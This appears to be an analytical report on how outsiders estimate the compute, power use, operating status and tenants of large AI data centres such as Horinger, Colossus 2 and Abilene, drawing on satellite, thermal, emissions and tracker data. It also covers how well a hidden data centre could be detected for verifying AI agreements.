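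Software affects how much of a chip's peak speed developers can use. Nvidia's CUDA is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who put the 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance. At that rate, Horinger's 105,000 910Cs would do the work of about 63,000 H100s, compared with 80,000 based on peak speed.

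Among the omitted factors, weak software makes Horinger less useful than one would expect from its H100-equivalents, while large, fast networks make it more useful. Tech Buzz China finds that Huawei's systems come closer to Nvidia's in inference limited by memory speed than in training. The 14 to 1 ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger fairly describes their peak arithmetic, but the practical gap could be larger for training and smaller for some kinds of inference.

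## Can outsiders tell whether a data centre is running, who uses it and for what?

Estimates of power and compute describe what a data centre's equipment could do. They do not show whether the site is switched on, how much power it actually draws, who rents it or what work its chips do. Public evidence on these questions gets scarcer in roughly that order. A well-timed image can often show that a site is running, but not what its chips are doing.

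### Vapour and moving fans at Horinger

A finished site changes little when seen from above. The Federation of American Scientists points out that even parked cars show only that staff are probably there. But working cooling equipment can leave traces in a sharp image, and Cottier and Bye used two such traces to judge which of Huawei's buildings at Horinger were running.

Water vapour above cooling towers is one sign that a data centre is running. Evaporative cooling towers blow out warm, moist air, and some of the moisture condenses into a white plume when it meets colder air. In an image from 5 March 2026, Epoch AI saw what looked like vapour above some of Building 1's towers and concluded that the building was still operating. Building 4 had its towers by then, but there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet running at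 full capacity.

A missing plume is weak evidence by itself, since a busy cooling tower may produce none on a warm, dry day. Comparing two buildings on the same campus on the same day is more convincing, because both have the same weather. The method does not work for sites with dry cooling, such as Microsoft's Fairwater.

The other trace is a coloured "ghost" around a spinning fan. Many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, and software combines the three pictures. Still objects look normal, but a fan blade moves between pictures, so each colour shows it in a different place. Epoch AI found these ghosts on Building 1 in June 2025, on Building 4 on 12 May 2026 and on Building 5 on 18 August. All three buildings also looked complete, and there were cars in front of Building 4.

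These are the latest dates on which each building could have started operating. Building 5 still looked unfinished on 12 May, so it could have started at any time in the following 14 weeks. Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the campus, where land clearing began in October 2023.

Fans can also turn when no chips are calculating, because engineers test cooling equipment, sometimes before the servers arrive. According to the Federation, analysts cannot read a fan's speed from an image, so a lightly loaded building may look the same as a fully loaded one.

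### The physics of thermal images

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which increases with their temperature. When a chiller starts, its coils and casing warm up, so it stands out from an identical unit that is off. To see this, an analyst only has to compare two similar units in the same image, but estimating power use in megawatts takes much more information.

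Nearly all of a data centre's waste heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, not as radiation. The formula in an earlier section suggests that one of Abilene's 24-fan chillers removes 1.28 MW of heat. If the chiller's top covers 30 square metres and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, it radiates only about 2 kW more than an equal area around it, which is less than 0.2% of the heat the chiller removes. An analyst would have to infer the rest from the temperature.

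The temperature is a poor guide to that heat because it also depends on the airflow. If the fans run at half speed, the same heat warms the air by twice as much, so a hot chiller may be carrying less heat than a cooler one with faster fans. In cooling towers, evaporation also carries heat away without warming the air much. Sun and wind change the temperature of every roof and casing on the site.

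Bare metal gives off less infrared radiation than concrete at the same temperature, so it can look colder than it is. Instruments that measure several infrared bands can correct for this. *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications* describes one, ECOSTRESS on the International Space Station, which has five bands and pixels of about 38 by 69 m.

The public Landsat 8 satellite has even coarser thermal pixels of 100 m. Its thermal images are often supplied at 30 m, but these are resampled from the 100 m data, according to *Remotely sensed terrestrial open water evaporation*. A building of 100,000 square metres fills about ten of the original pixels, each of which mixes roofs, cooling equipment and bare ground. Landsat satellites pass over only every 8 to 16 days, at around 10:30 in the morning, when the sun has begun to heat the roofs.

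The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, takes images with pixels as small as 3.5 m across, about 800 of which fit into one Landsat pixel. That is sharp enough to separate a row of chillers from the roof beside it, but a single fan 5.5 m wide would span less than two pixels.

### The Texas cryptocurrency mine

SatVu (formerly Satellite Vu), which owns HotSat-2, promotes its images with a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the picture shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are working and which parts of the campus are dormant. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that SatVu described this as a near-real-time view.

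The picture was at least two years old when SatVu released it in January 2026. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* notes that it came from the earlier HotSat-1 and that SatVu then had no satellite in orbit. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. The image may well distinguish active from idle equipment, but SatVu's published account includes no operating records from the mine to check it against.

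Some of the company's other claims are exaggerated. A SatVu executive told Payload that thermal images let customers see "what is happening underneath the structure", but the images show only the temperature of the outside, from which an analyst can sometimes infer activity inside. The company also advertises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared radiation. The 20 visits a day it mentions depend on a future group of satellites.

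SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents HotSat-2's first published images, which show two oil refineries, in Cuba and India, and a gas plant in Australia, but no data centres. The company says it photographed the Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. That suggests the satellite can detect activity before an announcement, but refinery equipment is much hotter than a data centre's.

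Drones can take sharper thermal pictures from close by. At Stargate Abilene, the data company SynMax found that all the heat exchangers on the first two buildings were warm. Warm heat exchangers show that something inside is producing heat, but they cannot rule out a test in which engineers use electric heaters in place of servers. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* nevertheless calls them "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The pictures cannot identify the chips either, and SynMax knew the model from the developer Crusoe's announcements. Nor did the pictures settle the opening date, which Crusoe gave as 30 September 2025 and another data company gave as 31 July.

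### Testing thermal estimates

Academic work on thermal images of data centres is at an early stage. A University of Wisconsin–Madison poster from HAQAST, a NASA air quality programme, used Landsat 8 images from the first half of 2022 to show that a data centre in Atlanta was warmer than its surroundings. The poster does not estimate the site's power or compare it with an ordinary building of the same size, and it leaves changes over time to future work.

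A dispute over a much larger study shows why the missing comparison matters. Researchers led by Andrea Marinoni at the University of Cambridge examined land temperatures around 8,472 data centres between 2004 and 2024, using data with a resolution of 500 m. They reported that the surroundings warmed by 2 °C on average, and by up to 9 °C, after the sites began operating. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, objects that concrete roofs and car parks alone could explain the warming. Most of the sites used only 10 to 20 MW, and their waste heat leaves in a plume instead of spreading evenly over the land.

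Judge works for the Uptime Institute, whose customers include data centre operators, but others have made the same objection. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers attributed much of the warming to replacing vegetation with buildings. The blogger Masley calculated that waste heat could account for at most 3% of the warming. If they are right, a warm spot in a coarse image may show only that someone has built there.

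To test whether thermal images can measure a data centre's power, researchers would need repeated images of a site whose hourly consumption they knew, taken in different weather and at different loads. There appears to be no such published study, and the Federation also left thermal imagery to future research. For now, it is best to treat a thermal image as evidence that equipment is on, not as a measurement of how much power it uses.

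### Capacity and consumption

Press reports often confuse a data centre's capacity with its consumption. TechSpot wrote that a Meta site "draws roughly 691 megawatts", but that figure was Epoch AI's estimate of how much the site could draw. If the site uses 60–80% of its capacity on average, as is typical, it would draw about 415 to 553 MW.

Consumption stays below capacity because operators size the equipment for the hottest days and the heaviest work, chips wait for data or repairs, and some racks may be empty. Empty racks are a particular problem for estimates in China, such as the one for Horinger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, write that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They also call the common assumption that China's data centres are largely empty "lazy", though their firm, SemiAnalysis,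 sells a competing dataset.

A meter reading would show how much power a site uses, but utilities generally keep individual customers' readings confidential. Any figure they disclose is usually the supply they have agreed to provide, as in Memphis, and actual use can be anywhere below that.

Public figures on consumption mostly cover whole countries or regions. In Ireland, data centres use 22% of the national grid's electricity, according to a work listed in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). For the United States, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) estimated the impact of 2,132 data centres across 52 balancing regions, the areas within which grid operators match supply and demand. Such totals are too broad to show what one site is doing. In a region with an average demand of 50 GW, a 1 GW data centre that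 went from 60% to 80% of its capacity would raise the total by 0.4%, which could be indistinguishable from the effect of a slightly warmer afternoon.

### Exhaust and gas deliveries at Colossus 2

Sites with their own gas turbines leave further evidence, because burning gas produces nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellite measurements to study the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2. They measured how much more nitrogen dioxide there was within 5 km of the turbines than in similar areas 10 to 20 km away, and compared that difference with the one for the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025.

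Between April and July 2026 this excess grew by about half the earlier average level near the site. The increase was the most anomalous among 656 urban locations in the United States. The excess had stayed small through March, while the turbines' combined capacity was below 0.7 GW, and rose as capacity reached 1.0 GW in April and 1.5 GW in May. The extra pollution followed the wind away from the site, and neither two nearby power plants nor construction work could explain it. This is strong evidence that the turbines were running, much stronger than a count of turbines in a photograph.

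The turbines' electricity output is harder to estimate. Qiang and colleagues used engineering data to estimate that the turbines emitted an average of 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour from April to July. About 98% came from turbines without catalytic filters, which emitted 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour. This implies that those units produced about 460 MW. They supplied 78% of the fleet's electricity, so the whole fleet would have averaged about 590 MW. Installed capacity was between 1.0 and 1.8 GW then, so estimating output from the number of turbines installed would have overstated it by a factor of roughly two to three.

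*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) gives a far higher estimate, made directly from satellite measurements. It puts average emissions at nearly 900 kg an hour, about 19 times the 47 kg in the permit for the site's permanent turbines. The two averages may not cover the same months. But at 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour, emitting 900 kg an hour would require more than 1.9 GW, more than the entire fleet could produce in July. Either the turbines polluted more than the engineering data suggest or the satellite estimate is too high. In both cases, calculating megawatts from exhaust could produce a large error.

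The method also works only if the turbines' emissions are high. The same study found that its analysis would not detect emissions from 41 turbines with catalytic filters if they emitted at the permitted rate. Complying with a strict air permit would therefore also hide this sign of activity.

Gas deliveries are a more promising measure of consumption, because a given amount of gas yields a fairly predictable amount of electricity. US pipeline companies publish contracts and scheduled deliveries for individual delivery points. Contracted capacity for the Southaven site rose on 7 May 2026, the month the turbines reached 1.5 GW. Qiang and colleagues used scheduled deliveries between mid-July and September to calculate emissions of 181 to 309 kg an hour, which is compatible with their engineering estimate. This evidence exists only where a site has its own gas supply, and leaves out any electricity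 from the grid.

### Who rents the chips

Even a perfect record of power use would not identify the customer. One site can involve several companies. At Abilene, Lancium owns the campus, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Permits usually name the companies that own or build the facilities, and a company that only rents the computing service may not need a permit.

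AI companies and their suppliers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Competitors can use a contract's size and location to work out how much compute a company expects to have and when. Stock market rules force some disclosure, but only from the companies they cover. Everlyn and colleagues report that in China the largest tenant, which leases about a fifth of national capacity, files no US-style annual report, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

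Tenants can change without any building work. When Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1's compute in May 2026, outsiders learned of it from the companies, and the same chips could keep running in the same building. Cloud companies can also divide one building among many customers and reassign its chips within hours, so such a site can have several users whose shares change over time.

Customers may also be in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much compute Chinese companies rent remotely. If cloud providers track this, they do not publish it and, as far as the author knows, do not tell the US government. Satellite images would show the chips' location in the provider's country, but not that the work came from elsewhere.

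### Training or serving

Training a model and serving it to customers both turn electricity into heat, and the same servers can often do either, as Huawei's at Horinger can. A company can switch chips between the two by loading different software.

Training a model and serving customers can differ in how their power use varies. Thousands of chips in a training run work in step, so they may all pause together while they save a copy of the model or wait for results. Meta reported that, while it was training Llama 3, a model released in 2024, such pauses could change a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. The training run also stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to figures cited by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. When a data centre serves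 customers, its power use tends to change more slowly, over the course of a day, as people sleep and wake.

A utility with second-by-second meter readings might recognise this difference. An outsider with one thermal image every few days would not, because the coolant and equipment warm up and cool down slowly, which smooths out short pauses. Operators can also hide the pattern, even unintentionally, by using batteries to protect the grid from sudden changes or by running both kinds of work in one building.

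Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart inside the building. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt large numbers of problems and rewarding the good answers. Most of the computation in that process generates answers, just as it does when a customer asks a question. Outsiders have no meter data to check SemiAnalysis's figures for how AI companies divide their power between training and inference.

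### Training across several sites

One training run can also use several data centres, but this is difficult because chips that share the work on a single copy of a model must exchange results constantly. Teague and colleagues note that copper links between racks reach only about 3 m, and the optical links commonly used for the next layer of the network reach about 50 m. Developers therefore pack these chips close together.

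Sites far apart can train a model together by exchanging less data. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites then combine their updates. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), an update with 16 bits per parameter is 2 terabytes, which a connection carrying 10 terabits per second would send in 1.6 seconds. That delay is tolerable if each training step takes much longer, especially if the chips can begin the next calculation while the data travels.

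Companies already train single models at more than one site. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 1,000 km apart, work on the same training job.

Sites can also combine their updates less often. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained eight copies of a model separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The resulting model performed as well as one trained conventionally, with 500 times less communication. This showed that sites do not always need a very fast connection between them, but the models had at most 400 million parameters, so the experiment did not establish that the method would work as well for the largest models.

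Outsiders can learn little about the size of a training run from a data centre's boundary on a map, because one run can be spread across several sites. Three sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each could do nearly as much work as one site three times as large. The fibre that connects sites usually runs underground, so from above these three would look the same as three sites working for different customers.

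## How much of the world's AI computing do public trackers cover?

Trackers can only study the sites they have found. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

| Date | Sites in the database | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | Not given | 26% |
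| July 2026 | More than 60 | About 27% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 (late November) | 46% |

The July figure comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which puts the sites' combined computing power at 12 million H100-equivalents. That total almost certainly includes buildings still under construction. If 12 million were 27% of the world's compute, the world total would be 44 million, more than twice what chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

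Part of the jump between July and September came from finding sites that were already running. The data behind Epoch AI's June study of record-setting sites does not include a Meta data centre in Hillsboro, Oregon, or the QTS campus known as Richmond 1. The data behind its September study includes both, and shows Hillsboro with 180 MW of IT power since November 2024. This fairly large site had therefore been operating for a year and a half before it entered the database.

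### How Epoch AI calculates the share

Coverage is the compute operating at the sites a tracker lists, divided by all the AI compute sold up to about three months earlier. The gap allows time for installation. For 31 March 2026, Epoch AI counted 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the sites it lists and estimated that companies had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, which gives a coverage of 26%.

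According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the estimated sales total includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Counting any chips from smaller designers, such as China's Cambricon, would raise the world total and lower the share of it that public trackers cover.

The assumed delay matters too, because sales are growing fast. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that roughly 15 million H100-equivalents of compute had been delivered. If those had been the only chips running at the end of March, coverage would have been 35% instead of 26%.

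These uncertainties help explain the wide interval, but errors in the sales total are probably not the main cause. Epoch AI's sales model differed from Nvidia's own figures by at most 15%, and an error of that size in the whole total would move the 46% estimate only to between 40% and 54%. The site estimates probably contribute more, since a wrong assumption about which chips a company installs can affect the estimates for all its sites.

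Small mistakes in the data matter much less. The June data still contained an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", which duplicates Google's Omaha site. If Epoch AI had counted it by accident, the March total would have been about 1% too high.

At 46% coverage, slightly more compute is outside the database than in it. Across the interval, the untracked compute could be anywhere from a quarter of the tracked amount to more than twice the tracked amount.

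### Which sites are missing?

Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it began operating in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete. Smaller sites are harder to find and individually less important, but together they can hold a lot of compute. At Colossus 1's ratio of compute to power, the 15 million H100-equivalents missing in March would fill about 185 sites of 100 MW, or 740 sites of 25 MW. Some of the missing compute was in larger sites, as at Hillsboro.

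The database's date limit may also exclude new chips installed in buildings that opened before 2024, even though those chips count towards worldwide sales.

Coverage is also uneven geographically. Epoch AI lists 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa, so five US states have 37 of the 99 sites. It uses a lower size threshold abroad to make the list more balanced, and has added sites in countries including Malaysia, Indonesia, Norway and Britain. But only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against treating it as a measure of where companies are building.

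Huawei's chip sales give a rough idea of how much computing public trackers miss in China. If Epoch AI has identified the chips correctly, Horinger and VNET Bayin Ulanqab together have about 267,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 29% of the 907,000 it estimates Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. The other 640,000 must be elsewhere, along with Huawei's older chips and the Nvidia chips in China.

### The search for large Chinese sites

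Cottier and Bye searched China's major data centre hubs for their study of Horinger and examined several of the largest candidates in detail. They concluded that only VNET Bayin Ulanqab and a Huawei campus in Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's compute. VNET Bayin Ulanqab may exceed it by more than that, since Epoch AI's estimate for the site is about 50% higher than Horinger's, though the difference is within the margin of error.

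This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's June data, which listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents and Horinger at 81,000. Epoch AI may have lowered its Zhangbei estimate since then. Its figures for Chinese sites can change a lot. For example, its September data listed Horinger at 150 MW of IT power by February 2026, but the site's November record lists only 42 MW for that month.

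The search is still useful evidence about the largest sites. Colossus 2 has many times the compute of any of these candidates, so a Chinese site of similar size in one of the hubs would have stood out. The search is less informative about sites elsewhere in China.

Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* describes a much larger Chinese site, a 1 GW data centre that the AI company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has reportedly finished with only Chinese chips and partly switched on. Its source is a Bloomberg story that cites one unnamed person. The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* repeats the story and adds that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment and that Bloomberg did not name the chips. There appears to be no independent check of the claim from satellite images or permits.

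Filling such a site with chips would be difficult. At Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip, 1 GW of IT power would supply about 670,000 chips, or nearly three-quarters of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. If the gigawatt includes cooling, it would supply closer to 480,000. The same person told Bloomberg that Z.ai had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. At 1.5 kW per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would need only about 15 MW. The report could therefore be right about the buildings and their power supply even if the site has far less compute than "1 GW" suggests.

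### How fast are the largest sites growing?

Partial coverage matters less for questions about the largest sites, because Epoch AI looked for those first. The database can also provide a minimum for the world's total, since its 99 sites have an estimated 15.7 GW of IT power between them. It is a poor basis for estimating each country's share, because the missing sites are more likely to be small, old or outside the United States.

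In its September study, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

| Record from | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

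New Carlisle then regained the lead with 1,037 MW. In the 99-site version of the database, Colossus 2 is ahead again, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

The record for compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It has grown faster than the record for power (3.3 times a year compared with 2.3), mainly because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

Both trends use only the largest site at each date, so a missing site would change them only if it were larger than the known record. Even hundreds of missing 50 MW sites would have no effect. Epoch AI thinks its compute trend probably lacks at least one record-setting site, possibly outside the United States. The compute trend also rests on only about ten data points. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates 1,000 times to imitate errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1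 times a year, or a doubling every 5 to 10 months.

The definition of a site also affects the record. In early November 2025, Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and nearby Council Bluffs had a combined capacity of 553 MW, according to Epoch AI's data. Counted as one site, they would have been well ahead of New Carlisle, which then had 398 MW.

### Where trackers disagree

SemiAnalysis groups Google's sites in this way. According to Data Center Richness, its ranking at the start of 2026 put Google's Omaha cluster first and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW. Their size estimates also differ. SemiAnalysis puts AI capacity in Google's Columbus cluster at about 500 MW. Epoch AI's figures for January 2026 add up to 555 MW for Google's Columbus and New Albany sites, or 692 MW with Lancaster, a city to the southeast. Both totals are within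 a factor of 1.4 of SemiAnalysis's estimate.

Figures for all American data centres conflict more visibly. In September 2026, Yglesias compared two charts of existing and planned data centres by state. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, measured capacity in gigawatts and showed Virginia with more than twice as much as Texas. The Pew Research Center counted data centres and showed Virginia with a much narrower lead. The two also used different data, and the Manhattan Institute was more generous about what counted as "planned". Epoch AI's list has twice as many sites in Texas as in Virginia because it covers only large AI sites.

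Even the number of data centres depends on who decides what counts as one site, since the US federal government does not treat data centres as a distinct regulatory category. Yglesias cites two NTT data centres in Virginia with a restaurant and a concrete-coating business between them. They count as two sites, but New Carlisle counts as one even though some of its buildings are farther apart than the NTT centres. Someone who negotiates data centre deals for a large technology company told him that even their team knew only roughly what competitors were building.

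A dispute about delays in 2026 was also largely about what each firm had counted. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that the research firm Sightline Climate expected up to half of the world's data centre projects due that year could be late. About 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no signs of construction. TechSpot presented what seem to be the same figures, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction, as figures for the United States. Sightline had some reason to expect delays, because 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was delayed, according to TMIA.

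SemiAnalysis rejected the claim in June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). It said Sightline had counted 12 GW of US capacity due in 2026, with about 5 GW under construction, but the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. It argued that Sightline's list missed many ordinary projects and included speculative ones that could never have opened in 2026.

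SynMax used another total. It expected the year's new capacity to fall at least 4 GW, or about 18%, short of a 22.6 GW target. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reports that SynMax's data also pointed to delays of more than three months at 40% of sites, which the companies denied. The 18% and 40% figures are compatible because the first measures capacity and the second counts sites, and a site can open several months late but still within the year.

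Knuhtsen and colleagues are probably right that announcements are a poor basis for a forecast, but they work for a firm that sells a competing dataset. They also point out that their 2026 forecast for large cloud companies' own sites had changed by only about 1% in six months. The forecast was therefore stable, but its accuracy can be judged only by how much capacity opens by the end of the year.

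### How accurate were past forecasts?

Epoch AI's launch announcement in November 2025 gave dates by which five American sites would reach 1 GW of total facility power. Readers can check those dates against Epoch AI's later estimates. The table converts IT power to total facility power using a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached between 9 February and 23 March 2026 |
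| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached between April and mid-June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 760–890 MW in late November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 810–950 MW in late November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Reached between September and early November 2026 |

All five forecasts were too early, two of them by at least six months. The comparison relies mostly on Epoch AI's own later figures, so some of the apparent delay could come from revised estimates of size. Epoch AI notes that companies also define "operational" differently, with some using the date a site first draws power and others the date its first computing clusters are running.

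At least one important forecast of size was more accurate. In the same announcement, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By late November it ranked first, with an estimated 1.475 million.

The June 2026 forecasts had mixed results even over a few months. Epoch AI expected Abilene to have about 1.0 million H100-equivalents on 1 November, and the site had 1.02 million later that month. It expected Meta Prometheus to reach 1.0 million in October, but the late November estimate was 770,000. It also expected a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 990,000 by mid-November, but later that month the campus was not among the five largest sites, where 770,000 would have been enough to place it.

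SynMax has published a larger test of its own forecasts, using its predictions from 8 September 2025 for 168 projects. Another data provider expected these projects to add 11 GW by the end of June 2026. Where the reported opening date was earlier than SynMax's earliest estimate, 99% of the capacity did not open on time, which suggests that satellite images are good at identifying unrealistic schedules. The success rate fell to 79% for reported dates between SynMax's earliest and median estimates, and to about 69% at the median. SynMax chose the measures itself, and a high score for predicting delays is easier to achieve when many projects are late.

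Images help with near-term forecasts, as the Vineland site in New Jersey shows. Its developer, DataOne, planned to deliver 100 MW by the end of 2025, but Knuhtsen and colleagues report that an image from 15 December showed workers still installing the chillers for the second 25 MW. The building's shell had gone up very quickly, so an analyst who watched only the walls and roof would have expected an earlier opening.

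Forecasts for early-stage sites depend more on permits and fuel. In June 2026, Oracle expected to start delivering its Stargate campus in New Mexico to the customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected the first power in 2029, because federal regulators had opened a full review of the gas pipeline the site needs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the last quarter of 2028.

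## Could a hidden data centre be found?

Most of the AI compute missing from Epoch AI's database is probably not secret. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and many of their buildings have no entry yet. A hidden data centre is one that its owner has not disclosed and that others have not identified. The public evidence is thin, but it suggests that searchers could usually recognise one above about 10 MW if the owner made no effort to hide it, and would often miss a smaller one.

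### Checking a site and searching a country

To search a country for a hidden data centre, an analyst has to look at a great many buildings and reject nearly all of them. Checking a known site, as the Federation of American Scientists did at Ajman and Memphis, starts with a location and often a company's claim to compare with the images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres. National technical means, such as satellites, suit the search because they need little or no access to the suspected country.

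Epoch AI's researchers find data centres by following leads from company announcements, news, social media posts and other databases, so their record shows less about how well a search without leads would work. Epoch AI expects to miss sites too obscure to appear in any of these sources. Even a large site that nobody is hiding can take a long time to find, as Meta's Hillsboro data centre did. An analyst could probably have recognised it in a sharp image, but would first have had to look there.

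Searching a whole country for a hidden data centre is expensive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the floor area of a 10 MW facility as about 2,000 square metres. Such a building fills only 20 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image, too few to show its cooling equipment. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so one complete set for a country of a million square kilometres would cost at least $15 million. A government could afford that, but it would still need software to search the images.

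### False alarms

Software that classifies almost every building correctly can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 candidate buildings, ten of which are hidden AI data centres. A program that finds all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

A government could still use such a program to decide where to look next. At $1,000 for a sharp image, checking all the flagged buildings would cost about $1 million. If the second check also had a 1% error rate, and its errors were unrelated to the first's, about ten false alarms would remain. In practice more than ten would remain, because a refrigerated warehouse that looks like a data centre in one image may well look like one in the next.

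Many of the data centres that a search correctly identified would also be irrelevant, because most data centres do not mainly serve AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that there were about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, and that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use. A searcher would need a list of declared sites to rule out, and then a way to tell whether the remaining sites held AI chips.

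### Clymer's image classifier

The main public evidence on automated searches comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that uses images to identify whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four facilities below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW and included a small university cluster.

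The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it does not establish 10 MW as the point where detection begins to fail. The program might have recognised a 6 MW site, for example. Four misses are also too few to show how often it would miss small sites.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites it covers. If the program found ten out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence, compared with at least 97% if it found 100 out of 100. The test also had to use data centres that someone had already identified, which may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found.

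Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the false alarm rate either, which is a more serious gap. A program can catch every large data centre by flagging a large share of all buildings. Without that rate, nobody can work out whether a national search with this program would leave a hundred buildings to check or a hundred thousand.

### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, combined Clymer's result with statistics on ordinary buildings to estimate the size at which each search method stops working. The table gives their ratings for a site that nobody is trying to hide. The power figure in the first row is based on the same ratio of compute to power as the other rows.

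| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Satellite images | Power records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large outdoor equipment | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Work | Work in part |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Fail | Work in part |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Fail | Fail |

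A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is about the smallest that Epoch AI normally includes. It would usually have all the visible features described earlier, from cooling equipment to a substation.

At 10,000, the best clue is cooling equipment that looks too big for the building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a group of tall towers on the ground beside a 2,000-square-metre building is odd. But 3% is still 30,000 of every million smaller buildings. A program that looked for any cooling tower would flag far too many buildings, so it would have to recognise the unusual size of the group.

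A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, because they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. It uses air-cooled chillers instead, as do hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers. These buildings contain 19% of all commercial floor space, so on average they are about six times as large as a typical commercial building. A chiller plant on a small building is therefore slightly unusual, but far too common to identify a data centre.

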